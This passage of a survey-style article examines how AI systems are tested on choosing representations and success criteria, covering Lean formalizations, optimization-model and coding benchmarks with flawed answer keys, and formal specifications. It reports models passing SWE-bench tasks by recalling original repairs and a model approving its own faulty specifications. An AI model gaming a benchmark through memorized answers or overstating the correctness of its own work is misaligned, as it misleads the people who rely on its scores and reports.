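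Lean code may also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$ and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model used the correct factorization, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, so the code compiled even though the original proof was wrong.

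Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. To bound the first $m$ derivatives of one function, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result uses $m+5$ and is therefore weaker. They don't dispute the theorem, but the Lean check gives no assurance that the paper's own argument is correct. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

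The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about which statement was proved. OpenAI described its result as a proof that the theory exists, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. But the official problem description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties, and *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code proves only weak existence. Lean's kernel can confirm the proof, but someone has to read the prize rules to decide whether the result meets them.

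### Choosing the definitions

All these tests measure how well a system translates a statement that somebody has already chosen. Translation is only part of choosing a representation. A mathematician developing a theory also decides which ideas to define and which of several equivalent forms to use. Li and colleagues cite a case study by Ilin and Nugent in which experts reviewed an AI agent's formalization and found the agent weakest at choosing definitions, not at filling in proofs.

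The choice of definition can matter even when both options are correct. A "perfect set" is a closed set with no isolated points. The original ProofNet spelled this out in more basic terms because Lean's library did not yet define perfect sets. A later edition uses the library's definition, which comes with many results already proved. On paper the two definitions are interchangeable, but in Lean a prover given the older one has to prove them equivalent before it can use those results.

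Experienced users of Lean already judge formalizations by what people can build on them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven such users, describes what happened after the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team already working on the 8-dimensional case tried to clean up the code, then decided it was better to throw it away and write their own, with plenty of help from AI. The discarded code had passed the checker but was of little use for further work.

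Large projects test definitions in a similar way, because later theorems depend on them. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that in November Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. A badly translated definition could have made hundreds of later results impossible to prove. But the people who wrote the Stacks Project had already decided what to define.

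To test that decision, a tester could give several systems the same informal theory and let each write its own definitions. A fixed prover would then attempt the same list of later theorems from each set of definitions, with the same computing budget, and the score would be the number it proved. The tester would first have to check the definitions against known examples, because a contradictory set would make every theorem provable and get a perfect score. Each system would also need time to prove basic results about its definitions, or the winner would be whichever system stayed closest to Lean's existing library. The tester would still have to use judgment in choosing the later theorems, and a different list could favor different definitions.

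## Representation as modeling: equations, variables and statistical tasks

Unlike a theorem to be translated into Lean, a hospital's problem does not start out exact, so someone has to decide which facts to turn into variables and which to leave out. In some tests, an AI system must turn a described situation into an optimization model, which a program can then solve. In others, it must choose a statistical task and the variables for it.

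### From a description to an optimization model

An optimization model has decision variables (the quantities someone can choose), an objective (the quantity to make as large or as small as possible) and constraints (the limits on the choice). Suppose the hospital has four nurse shifts a week to divide between home visits and phone calls. A shift of visits prevents three returns and a shift of calls prevents two. The hospital's car is free for two shifts and its phone desk for three. If $x$ is the number of shifts spent on visits and $y$ the number spent on calls, the model is

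$$\max\; 3x + 2y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le 2,\quad y \le 3,\quad x + y \le 4,\quad x, y \ge 0$$

Visits prevent more returns than calls, so the best plan is two shifts of visits, the most the car allows, and two shifts of calls. This prevents 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 returns.

Real descriptions often leave more to the modeler. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, give the example of a power company that has to decide which generators to run each hour. Switching a generator on costs money, so the model needs a variable $y_{i,t}$ for whether generator $i$ starts up in hour $t$, along with the constraint

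$$y_{i,t} \ge u_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1}$$

where $u$ is 1 when the generator is on and 0 when it is off. If the generator was off an hour ago and is on now, the right side is 1, which forces the model to count a startup and pay for it. A modeler who forgets this constraint gets free startups.

Testers usually grade a generated model by running a solver on it and comparing the optimal value with a reference value. This takes little effort, and models that use different variables can all get credit.

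### A right answer from a wrong model

Now suppose an AI system leaves out the phone desk, so its model lacks the constraint $y \le 3$. The best plan uses only two shifts of calls anyway, so the faulty model also gives 10 and passes. The error appears only when the desk becomes scarce:

| Shifts available at the phone desk | Correct model | Model without the desk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
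| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 10 |

With one desk shift, the hospital can prevent only 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 returns, but the faulty model still plans two shifts of calls. Comparing the two models on several sets of inputs can reveal errors in constraints that may not affect the result for a single set. The choice of inputs matters, since lowering the limit from 3 to 2 would not have revealed the fault.

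A good model can also get a failing mark. A model that counts profit in cents instead of dollars recommends the same plan, but its optimal value is a hundred times the reference answer.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how often faulty optimization models still give the right optimal value. They took 326 correct models and planted single errors in them, such as a reversed inequality or a missing constraint. Of the 5,545 faulty models, 23.8% gave the right value, as did 42% of those with a missing constraint.

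Their own method needs no reference value. It changes the inputs and checks whether the result moves in the wrong direction. A larger budget can never make the best plan worse, so a model whose result gets worse when the budget rises must contain an error. These tests caught 40.4% of the faulty models that had the right value and flagged none of the 326 correct ones. An earlier method, which flags a model if its result barely moves when a limit changes drastically, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct models, because often a limit has no effect when another one is tighter.

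The 40.4% depends on having a trusted list of the problem's constraints. Without one, Li and Hai's tests caught none of the missing constraints, because an unchanged result doesn't prove there is an error. But benchmark makers usually have a reference model, or could write one, and can solve both it and the generated model on changed data, as in the table above. For this to work, the generated program must read its numbers from a separate file, which many benchmarks don't require.

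Planted errors may not resemble the ones AI systems make. Li and Hai also tested 562 models that Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, had written for real benchmark problems. All 562 gave the right value, which is the usual criterion for passing. The tests flagged 155, and a case-by-case review of those found real defects in about 36. So at least 6% of the 562 were defective, and the share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 407.

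### Benchmarks with faulty answer keys

The reference values are often wrong too. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven benchmarks, and at least three other experts checked each error they found. Errors included contradictory descriptions and missing data as well as wrong answers. IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry, was the worst of the seven. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) then reviewed the problems in three benchmarks four times over a month and corrected them.

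| Benchmark | Best reported score | Score on corrected copy | Flawed, per Xiao and colleagues | Flawed, per Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 97.3% | – | at least 26% | – |
| MAMO-Complex | 85.8% | 92.3% (OptiMind) | at least 24% | 51% |
| IndustryOR | 57% | 83.2% (GPT-5) | at least 54% | 50% |
| OptMATH | – | 91.0% (OptiMind) | – | 41% |

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) gives the best reported scores, which it calls optimistic upper bounds. These scores are hard to interpret. If every flaw in IndustryOR caused a correct model to be marked wrong, a perfect modeler would score at most 46%, yet the best system scored 57%. Some flaws evidently don't change the answer, and some teams may have tested on partly corrected copies. Systems trained on similar data may also have learned to repeat the same mistakes.

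The language model GPT-OSS-20B scored 40–60% on the original versions of the three benchmarks and 70–90% on the corrected ones, so much of what had looked like poor modeling was due to errors in the benchmarks.

The two audits' results for MAMO-Complex also differ by a factor of two, so whether a problem counts as "flawed" seems to depend on how strict the auditor is. In 2026, Li and Hai used a narrower, mechanical check on NL4Opt and found 18 of 207 problems in which the optimal value of the benchmark's published model differed from the published answer, whether or not the solver required whole numbers.

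Researchers have dealt with the flaws differently, so scores on "IndustryOR" can now come from different versions of the test. Zhang and colleagues repaired problems, while *OptiSkill* (2026) used only 42 of the original 100. Dropping problems may also make a test easier if those with long or complicated descriptions are more likely to contain mistakes.

Newer benchmarks are meant to be harder, cleaner or both. RetailOpt-190 has hand-checked solutions and constraints that all matter at once, and the best score the survey reports on it is 31.1%. According to *OptSkills* (2026), MIPLIB-NL starts from 223 real industrial models, with roughly a thousand to a million variables and constraints, and derives a description in ordinary language from each. Every description therefore has a matching formal model.

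*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EfficientOpt, a set of 561 expert-reviewed tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.3% right, ahead of GPT-5.5 (79.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (78.8%). All three companies have since released newer models, so the best score today is probably higher. The 11 language models tested averaged 93.9% accuracy on problems that split into independent pieces, but 27.3% on five tasks that call for adding variables gradually during the solution. EfficientOpt still checks one value on one set of inputs, but its programs read their data separately, so its makers could add changed inputs fairly easily.

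It also helps to let the language model run its program and revise it. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine benchmarks with small open models. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 46.5% to 65.2%. Also requiring it to write out its variables, objective and constraints first, and keep them up to date, raised the score only to 67.5% and used 84% more tokens. For several other models, the written formulation made no difference or lowered the score.

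### Which statistical task is it?

An optimization benchmark at least tells the system what kind of model to write. Someone with a spreadsheet and a vague worry doesn't know whether to compare two averages, fit a regression or sort patients into groups. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, test this earlier choice. Their StatFormBench has 1,013 cases from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science cases. Each case describes an informal goal and some data, and the language model has two subtasks:

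1. Name the kind of statistical problem. There are 20 broad categories and 85 narrow ones.
2. Pick out the relevant variables and give each its role, such as the outcome or a possible cause.

Across 14 language models tested without special prompting, the best accuracy on the narrow categories was 72.0%. The best score for overlap between the chosen and correct variables was 63.2. No model was consistently best at both subtasks, and more elaborate prompts brought small or inconsistent gains.

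A common measure of overlap divides the number of variables that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the correct variables for the hospital are whether the patient returned, whether a nurse called and how ill the patient was. If a model picks the first two and adds the patient's age, its set and the correct one share two of four variables, an overlap of 50%. This measure treats all variables alike, though leaving out the phone call would ruin the study and adding age might improve it.

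The difference in results between the subtasks is evidence that choosing a method and choosing variables are partly separate skills. But most of the answers come from textbooks, where a problem usually illustrates its chapter's method. The hospital could reasonably use either a logistic regression or a day-by-day model of returns and deaths. If the answer key allows only one category, some of the 28% marked wrong may be defensible choices.

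*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) avoids this problem by testing a mistake that can be derived mathematically. Suppose the hospital wants to know which patients would be at risk without extra care, so that it can give them that care. Say its records show that nurses called 80% of the sickest patients, who return 40% of the time without calls and 20% with them. Their recorded return rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. Moderately ill patients, who got no calls, returned 30% of the time. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank the sickest patients as safer, and a hospital that follows the ranking will take away the calls that were helping them.

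In symbols, the hospital needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected outcome $Y$ without the intervention for a patient with characteristics $X$, and the naive model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. One remedy is to train only on patients who got no calls ($T = 0$), since

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T = 0]$$

This holds if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to call was unrelated to how they would have fared without a call. There must also be some uncalled patients with each combination of those characteristics.

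Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint about the problem, the five newest models handled it correctly in 23% of child welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, all 11 models handled the problem correctly 99–100% of the time. Describing the intervention and what the predictions were for was nearly always enough for the newest models.

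The low figures partly reflect an ambiguous request. One GPT-6 Astra response described its output as predicted risk under past screening practices, which was accurate but not the target the test required. A human statistician would probably have asked which was intended. But in 57% of the newest models' child welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, while the code did not adjust for this. The models could identify the problem and fix it when prompted, so the missing skill was judging that it mattered here.

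Users may not notice. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of such design choices.

### Modeling contests

Student contests come closer to testing the whole modeling process. In the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) and its Chinese counterpart, the CUMCM, teams spend several days on an open-ended question, choose their own assumptions and write a report. Many different models could be acceptable, so there is often no single correct value to check a report against.

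*How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares language models with human experts on MCM problems, grades seven stages of the work separately, from identifying the problem and stating assumptions to building the model and analyzing the results. Each stage has three to five criteria written for each problem, worth 100 points in total. A system can therefore lose marks for a bad assumption even if its later calculations are perfect, although whether an assumption is bad is still a matter of opinion.

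*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) uses problems from both contests but grades solutions automatically, combining scoring rules, feasibility checks and statements for Lean to verify. For a staffing problem, a feasibility check could confirm that a timetable never uses more nurses than are available, but it couldn't establish whether the team was right to assume that nobody calls in sick.

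In *StatABench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis, the best agent system scored 61.86 out of 100 on open-ended modeling problems. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, scored 68.6% on the closed questions.

### Right models that differ in usefulness

One correct representation can make a problem much easier than another. In one puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares. Most people start by placing dominoes, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. Counting the squares by color shows that the task is impossible. Opposite corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

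In 1990, the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave this problem to people with different versions of the board. Some boards were blank, some were colored, some had the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and some had "bread" and "butter". The bread-and-butter group solved it about twice as fast as the blank-board group and needed fewer hints. All the boards described the same problem correctly, but the words drew attention to the pairing that the proof needs.

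Kaplan and Simon argued that people search for a new representation much as they search for a solution, using rules of thumb to narrow the possibilities. One rule is to notice what stays the same in every failed attempt. On this board, the last two uncovered squares always have the same color. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, such theories generally fail to explain insight, but Kaplan and Simon's account is an exception.

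When the question changes, the same representation may not be enough. If someone removes one black and one white square instead, counting colors only shows that 31 of each remain, which doesn't prove that the dominoes fit. They always do, but proving it takes a different representation, such as a closed loop that visits every square of the full board once. Removing one square of each color leaves one or two stretches of the loop, each with an even number of squares, so dominoes can cover them end to end.

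The same thing happens in optimization. In one EfficientOpt task, production units share a limited supply of labor. GPT-5.5 used a variable for every way of running every unit, while the expert formulation used a single price for labor and one further variable per unit. Both gave the same optimal value, but the solver took about 236 times as long on GPT-5.5's formulation. Over all the tasks that each language model solved correctly, total solver time was 1.5 to 2 times that of the expert formulations but only about half that of conventional ones, so the language models were choosing fairly good representations. The gap between language models and experts may be smaller on ordinary problems, because Li and colleagues designed these tasks around expert techniques.

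A model's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. Of 735 correct models that were smaller than the expert's, 61% took longer to solve. Whether a system used the expert's technique isn't a reliable guide either. On the labor problem, Gemini also modeled the production choices directly, but its model took 16.18 seconds to prepare and solve, compared with 16.27 for the expert's.

### Crediting what a representation makes easier

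Yang and colleagues, whose general framework for AI discovery was described earlier, would therefore judge a representation by what it improves instead of comparing it with a reference answer. It could improve predictions on new data, improve predictions of an intervention's effects, give a more compact description, or help solve related problems. A tester could hide an important variable, or supply data at a misleading scale, and see whether the system's new representation brings any of these improvements. They propose this as a protocol and report no scores from it.

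This seems the right approach, since a tester can measure solver time or prediction error without deciding which variables a good modeler would have picked. But the representation has to be correct first, because leaving out a constraint can also make a model faster to solve. The improvement being measured also has to suit the model's purpose. In the example of the sickest patients, the model that best predicts the hospital's records would do harm, so the tester should measure how well a model predicts returns when nobody calls.

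A short solution can be misleading too, if the work has merely moved into the representation. A system could define a variable that equals 1 when the dominoes fit and 0 when they don't, and then "solve" the chessboard by reading off its value. One protection is to count the length of both parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{representation}) + L(\text{solution given the representation})$$

Another is to test the representation on problems that its author hasn't seen. Using the two colors answers the question for any two missing squares of the same color, on a board of any size, while a variable that only stores the answer for one board doesn't help with other boards.

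## Success criteria that run: tests and formal specifications

After choosing a model, the hospital still needs a rule for success. If the rule is a program that reads the trial's data and returns a verdict, a tester can run it on simulated trials, as described earlier, and count its mistakes. Software developers routinely check their tests this way, because the tests are also programs and can be faulty. A criterion can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass an incorrect one (a false acceptance).

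### What the two error rates do to a result

Suppose a test suite (a set of tests that a program must pass) passes 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and one submission in five is right. Of 100 submissions, 20 are right and 18 of those pass. The other 80 are wrong and 32 of those pass. The suite therefore accepts 50 submissions, of which only 18, or 36%, are right. In general, if a share $b$ of submissions is right and the suite falsely rejects a share $r$ of the right ones and falsely accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted submissions that are right is

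$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)f}$$

The same suite gives much better results when more of the submissions are right. If 80 of 100 submissions are right, 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so 90% of the accepted submissions are right. With the weaker submissions, removing every false rejection would raise that share from 36% to only 38%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 53%.

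Like errors in expert labels, these errors squeeze benchmark scores together. The share of submissions that pass is

$$b(1-r) + (1-b)f = f + b(1-r-f)$$

or $0.4 + 0.5b$ in the example. A system that is right 20% of the time scores 50%, a perfect one scores 90%, and a true gap of 10 points between two systems shrinks to 5.

A high catch rate on its own is weak evidence that a test suite is good, because a suite that fails every program also catches every bug. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting the catch rate alongside the share of legitimate programs that the suite rejects.

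### Finding wrong programs

One way to get wrong programs is mutation testing, in which a tool makes one small change to a correct program and checks whether any test now fails. Suppose the hospital's program counts a return if `days <= 30`, and the tool changes this to `days < 30`. A test with a return on day 10 gives the same result either way, so only a test with a return on exactly day 30 exposes the bug. The share of planted bugs that a suite catches is its mutation score. Some changes are harmless, and no test could or should catch them. For example, if days are whole numbers, `days < 31` does exactly what the original did.

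Planted bugs may not resemble real ones, as with the planted errors in optimization models. *QTestBench* (2026) checked this for quantum computing. It ran tests written by AI models on correct code, on models' own wrong solutions and on code with planted faults. Each model's tests detected the two kinds of bug at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had detection scores of 0.80 and 0.83, and its tests were the best overall. Gemini 3 Pro's tests scored higher for accepting correct code (0.96 compared with 0.88) but caught fewer bugs (0.67). DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder wrote such strict tests that they scored only 0.42 and 0.37 for accepting correct code.

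Programming contests provide millions of real wrong submissions, but many share the same mistake. If 90 of 100 wrong programs crash on an empty list and the other ten have ten different bugs, a suite that tests only the empty list catches 90% of the programs but only one of the 11 bugs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) addresses this by recording which tests each wrong program fails, then choosing programs whose patterns of failure differ as much as possible. On the resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, the best AI methods for generating tests caught only 60% of the wrong programs.

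Human-checked test suites can do better. Those in *AetherCode* (2025), a set of contest problems, accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one that the benchmark's makers had collected. But a suite that rejects all 30 wrong programs in a random sample could still accept nearly 10% of wrong programs overall, at 95% confidence.

For repairs to existing software, developers often require a test to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source projects, combines such tests with others that pass both before and after the repair, to confirm that it broke nothing else (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Running the tests before and after the repair checks the success criterion on only one faulty program and one correct one, so it can't show whether the tests would accept a different correct repair.

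AI models can write tests that expose a fault, but some do it much better than others. *VIBEPASS* (2026) asks a model to judge whether a program is faulty and to write a test that triggers the fault. Requiring the test as well as the judgment lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by 32.4 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 7.6. Telling the strongest models that the program had a fault hardly helped and sometimes hurt, because it pushed them to write tests when they were unsure.

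### AI-written tests that demand too much

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, collected 1,560 right and 904 wrong solutions to 164 short Python problems. They had models write test suites from the problem descriptions alone. The suites written by four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, caught 94–98% of the wrong solutions but passed only 19–42% of the right ones.

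The largest model's test suites passed 42% of the correct solutions and about 3% of the wrong ones. If one submission in five were correct, 76% of the accepted solutions would be correct, about twice the share in the first example, but the suites would have rejected more than half of the correct solutions. The same model did much better when it judged solutions directly, scoring 0.90 on a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for its test suites.

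Most of the faulty suites ran properly but expected the wrong output. Chen and colleagues first tried discarding any suite that rejected a known correct solution. For the Qwen models, the surviving suites rejected at most about 5% of other correct solutions, but only 20–39% of suites survived. Keeping the tests and replacing each wrong expected output with the known correct solution's output worked better. This raised the usable share of one model's suites from 21% to 69%, and they still caught 95% of the wrong solutions. The model had evidently chosen inputs that exposed errors but miscalculated the expected outputs. Many of the still unusable suites required a program to raise an error in situations the description never mentioned.

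Both remedies need a right solution to start from. On a real task, finding one may be the reason for writing the tests.

These were mostly small, older models that answered without reasoning first. When an Opus model reasoned before writing its tests, the gap between judging and test writing fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1's gap did not shrink. In *QTestBench*, Gemini 3 Pro's tests had the opposite problem, accepting nearly all correct code but missing many bugs. One model's result is therefore a poor guide to whether another model's tests will be too strict or too lax.

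### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

People also write tests that are too strict. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tests from SWE-bench by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used as a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning it.

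OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of implementation that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

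One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to write as part of the repair, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another task, the description mentions only one of the three problems that the original repair fixed, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. It covers 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

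Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. An overly strict test rewards this kind of memory, since a model that remembers the original repair can pass where an equally good programmer would fail.

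OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but it published the examples and also exposed a flaw in its own model's scores. Flaws in the tests were hard for the earlier reviewers to spot because each set of tests accepted the original repair. Running the tests on a few repairs by programmers who had not seen the original would probably have revealed the `get_annotation` problem at once.

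OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

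The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether the model passed those tasks because of incomplete tests, lucky guesses or memory.

### Specifications that cover every case

A test suite checks selected cases, while a formal specification sets out in logic what a program must do for every allowed input. Its precondition defines which inputs are allowed, and its postcondition defines which outputs are correct for each input. A program called a verifier can then check a proof that the code meets the specification. As with theorems in Lean, the proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

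Let $\phi$ be the set of correct programs and $\hat\phi$ the set that a written specification admits. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, call the specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits all of them:

$$\hat\phi \subseteq \phi \quad\text{(sound)}, \qquad \phi \subseteq \hat\phi \quad\text{(complete)}$$

An unsound specification accepts some incorrect programs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct programs. Nobody can list all correct programs, so testers usually check specifications on particular inputs and outputs.

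Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent. Four faulty specifications each fail on a different kind of case:

| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Forbids repeated numbers | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
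| Doesn't require a sorted list | Allows the list 3, 2, 3 |
| Doesn't allow "not found" | Rejects −1 as the answer when looking for 24 |
| Doesn't require the first position | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 |

The benchmark has 581 harder problems from the contest site Codeforces. Many of the wrong cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that got every case right on 77.8% of problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Opus 4.6. Three open models managed 21.5–25.5%, partly because they often wrote specifications that didn't compile. The developers of all these models have since released stronger ones.

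GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether specifications accept valid inputs and correct outputs. Its actual score was nearly 19 points lower because some specifications that passed those tests also accepted invalid inputs or incorrect outputs. The model was also unreliable at judging its own work, approving 49 of 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one case.

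Writing a criterion and meeting it also seem to be partly separate skills. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 (82%) when asked for an ordinary Python program instead. Some of the wrong specifications may come from unfamiliarity with the specification language, Verus, but the model had documentation, a worked example and feedback from the verifier. *VERINA* (2025) found a similar difference on 189 problems in Lean. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%.

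*VERINA* makes its wrong cases by mutating outputs. If a program should remove the third item from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the right output is 1, 2, 4, 5. The wrong outputs include 1, 2, 4, which has lost an extra item, and 2, 2, 4, 5, in which the first item has changed. Each breaks a different clause of the postcondition, so if a postcondition accepts one of them, that shows which clause is missing.

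In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted changes in the specifications instead. They made 943 altered versions of specifications that matched a trusted reference, and ran them on the reference's collection of right and wrong cases. The cases exposed 82% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made the postcondition stricter.

Wang and colleagues expected this result. They kept a change only if the existing program still met the altered specification, and the correct sample outputs came from a reference program that presumably behaved the same way. For example, a specification for sorting patients by age might also require patients of the same age to stay in their original order. If the reference program happens to keep that order, its outputs can't show that the requirement is unnecessary. Only a correct program that handles ties differently can show that. SWE-bench Verified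 had the same weakness because it supplied only one correct repair for each task.

Passing the verifier was also weak evidence that a specification was right. Of 7,081 AI-written specifications that had passed it with their programs, only 42.3% also passed three further checks, which tested them for emptiness, ran them on the sample cases and compared them with the reference. The rest are not all wrong, because the comparison can fail when a proof is too hard for the verifier. But 23.6% of the specifications failed on the sample cases, where a failure usually gives a concrete counterexample.

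### Whose view of what was wanted?

All these error rates depend on someone having labeled the solutions right or wrong. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on human work more directly, because a model has to write a specification for each of 161 programming problems and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. In the original experiments, no system did this for more than 3 problems.

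*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer AI agents on the benchmark and concluded that the hidden specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. Thakur and colleagues reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In three rounds, Opus 4.6 wrote specifications judged valid for 159 problems, but could prove that its specification matched the hidden one for only 67. By that count, the benchmark falsely rejected 58% of the model's valid answers. The figure is approximate because the agents themselves judged validity, though Sosso and colleagues inspected their judgments.

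Correcting the references would not eliminate all the mismatches. On the 80 problems whose hidden specifications and supporting definitions were sound, the model still wrote a valid specification for 78 but matched the reference for only 65. This gap arose mainly because a description can have more than one reasonable reading, for example when it doesn't say what to do with an empty list. Sosso and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. It produced 290, and only 15 matched the reference.

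The hospital would face this limit if it simulated a trial in which phone calls prevent fifty returns and one more patient dies at home. Someone would have to decide whether that trial is a success before anyone could count errors in the success rule. The simulation can estimate how many patients die, but it can't determine how many deaths the hospital should tolerate. Counting errors only on trials that several people label the same way would leave out the contested cases, as the filtering in TASTE does.

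### Hiding the scoring rule

In the tests so far, the model writes a criterion for someone else to use. In research, it often needs one for itself, to tell whether its work is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with altered versions of four TasteVal tasks. They removed the scoring program, the validation data and the scores that a model normally sees after each submission. In the new description, they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked.

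| Model | Compute multiplier, rule visible | Rule hidden | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. Both models lost about half their efficiency, but neither drop is statistically significant, because with only four tasks the intervals for the share retained include 100%. The human experts could see the scoring rule while they worked, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with experts who could not see it.

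In almost every run, both models responded by building their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores were often poor predictors of the hidden scores. The two models lost similar shares of their efficiency, so there is no clear sign that Opus 5.0's seemingly better approach helped.

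The multiplier measures the quality of these evaluation sets only indirectly, because the models also lost the feedback that normally guides their experiments. A tester could assess the sets directly by scoring all of a run's submissions on both the model's own set and the hidden one. Each pair of submissions that the two sets rank in opposite order would count as an error in the model's set. This would distinguish a model that chose a poor criterion from one that chose a good criterion but made little progress on it.

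## Success criteria in words: rubrics

A program can check whether a finished trial met its success rule, but not whether the plan for the trial was any good. For written work like this, testers usually rely on a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A grader, human or AI, decides whether the work meets each criterion. A short rubric for plans to test the hospital's phone calls might look like this:

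| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Assigns the calls by lottery | 5 |
| Counts deaths at home as well as returns | 5 |
| Counts returns to any hospital | 3 |
| Calculates how many patients the trial needs | 3 |
| Says what would end the trial early | 1 |
| Promises that the calls will work | −3 |

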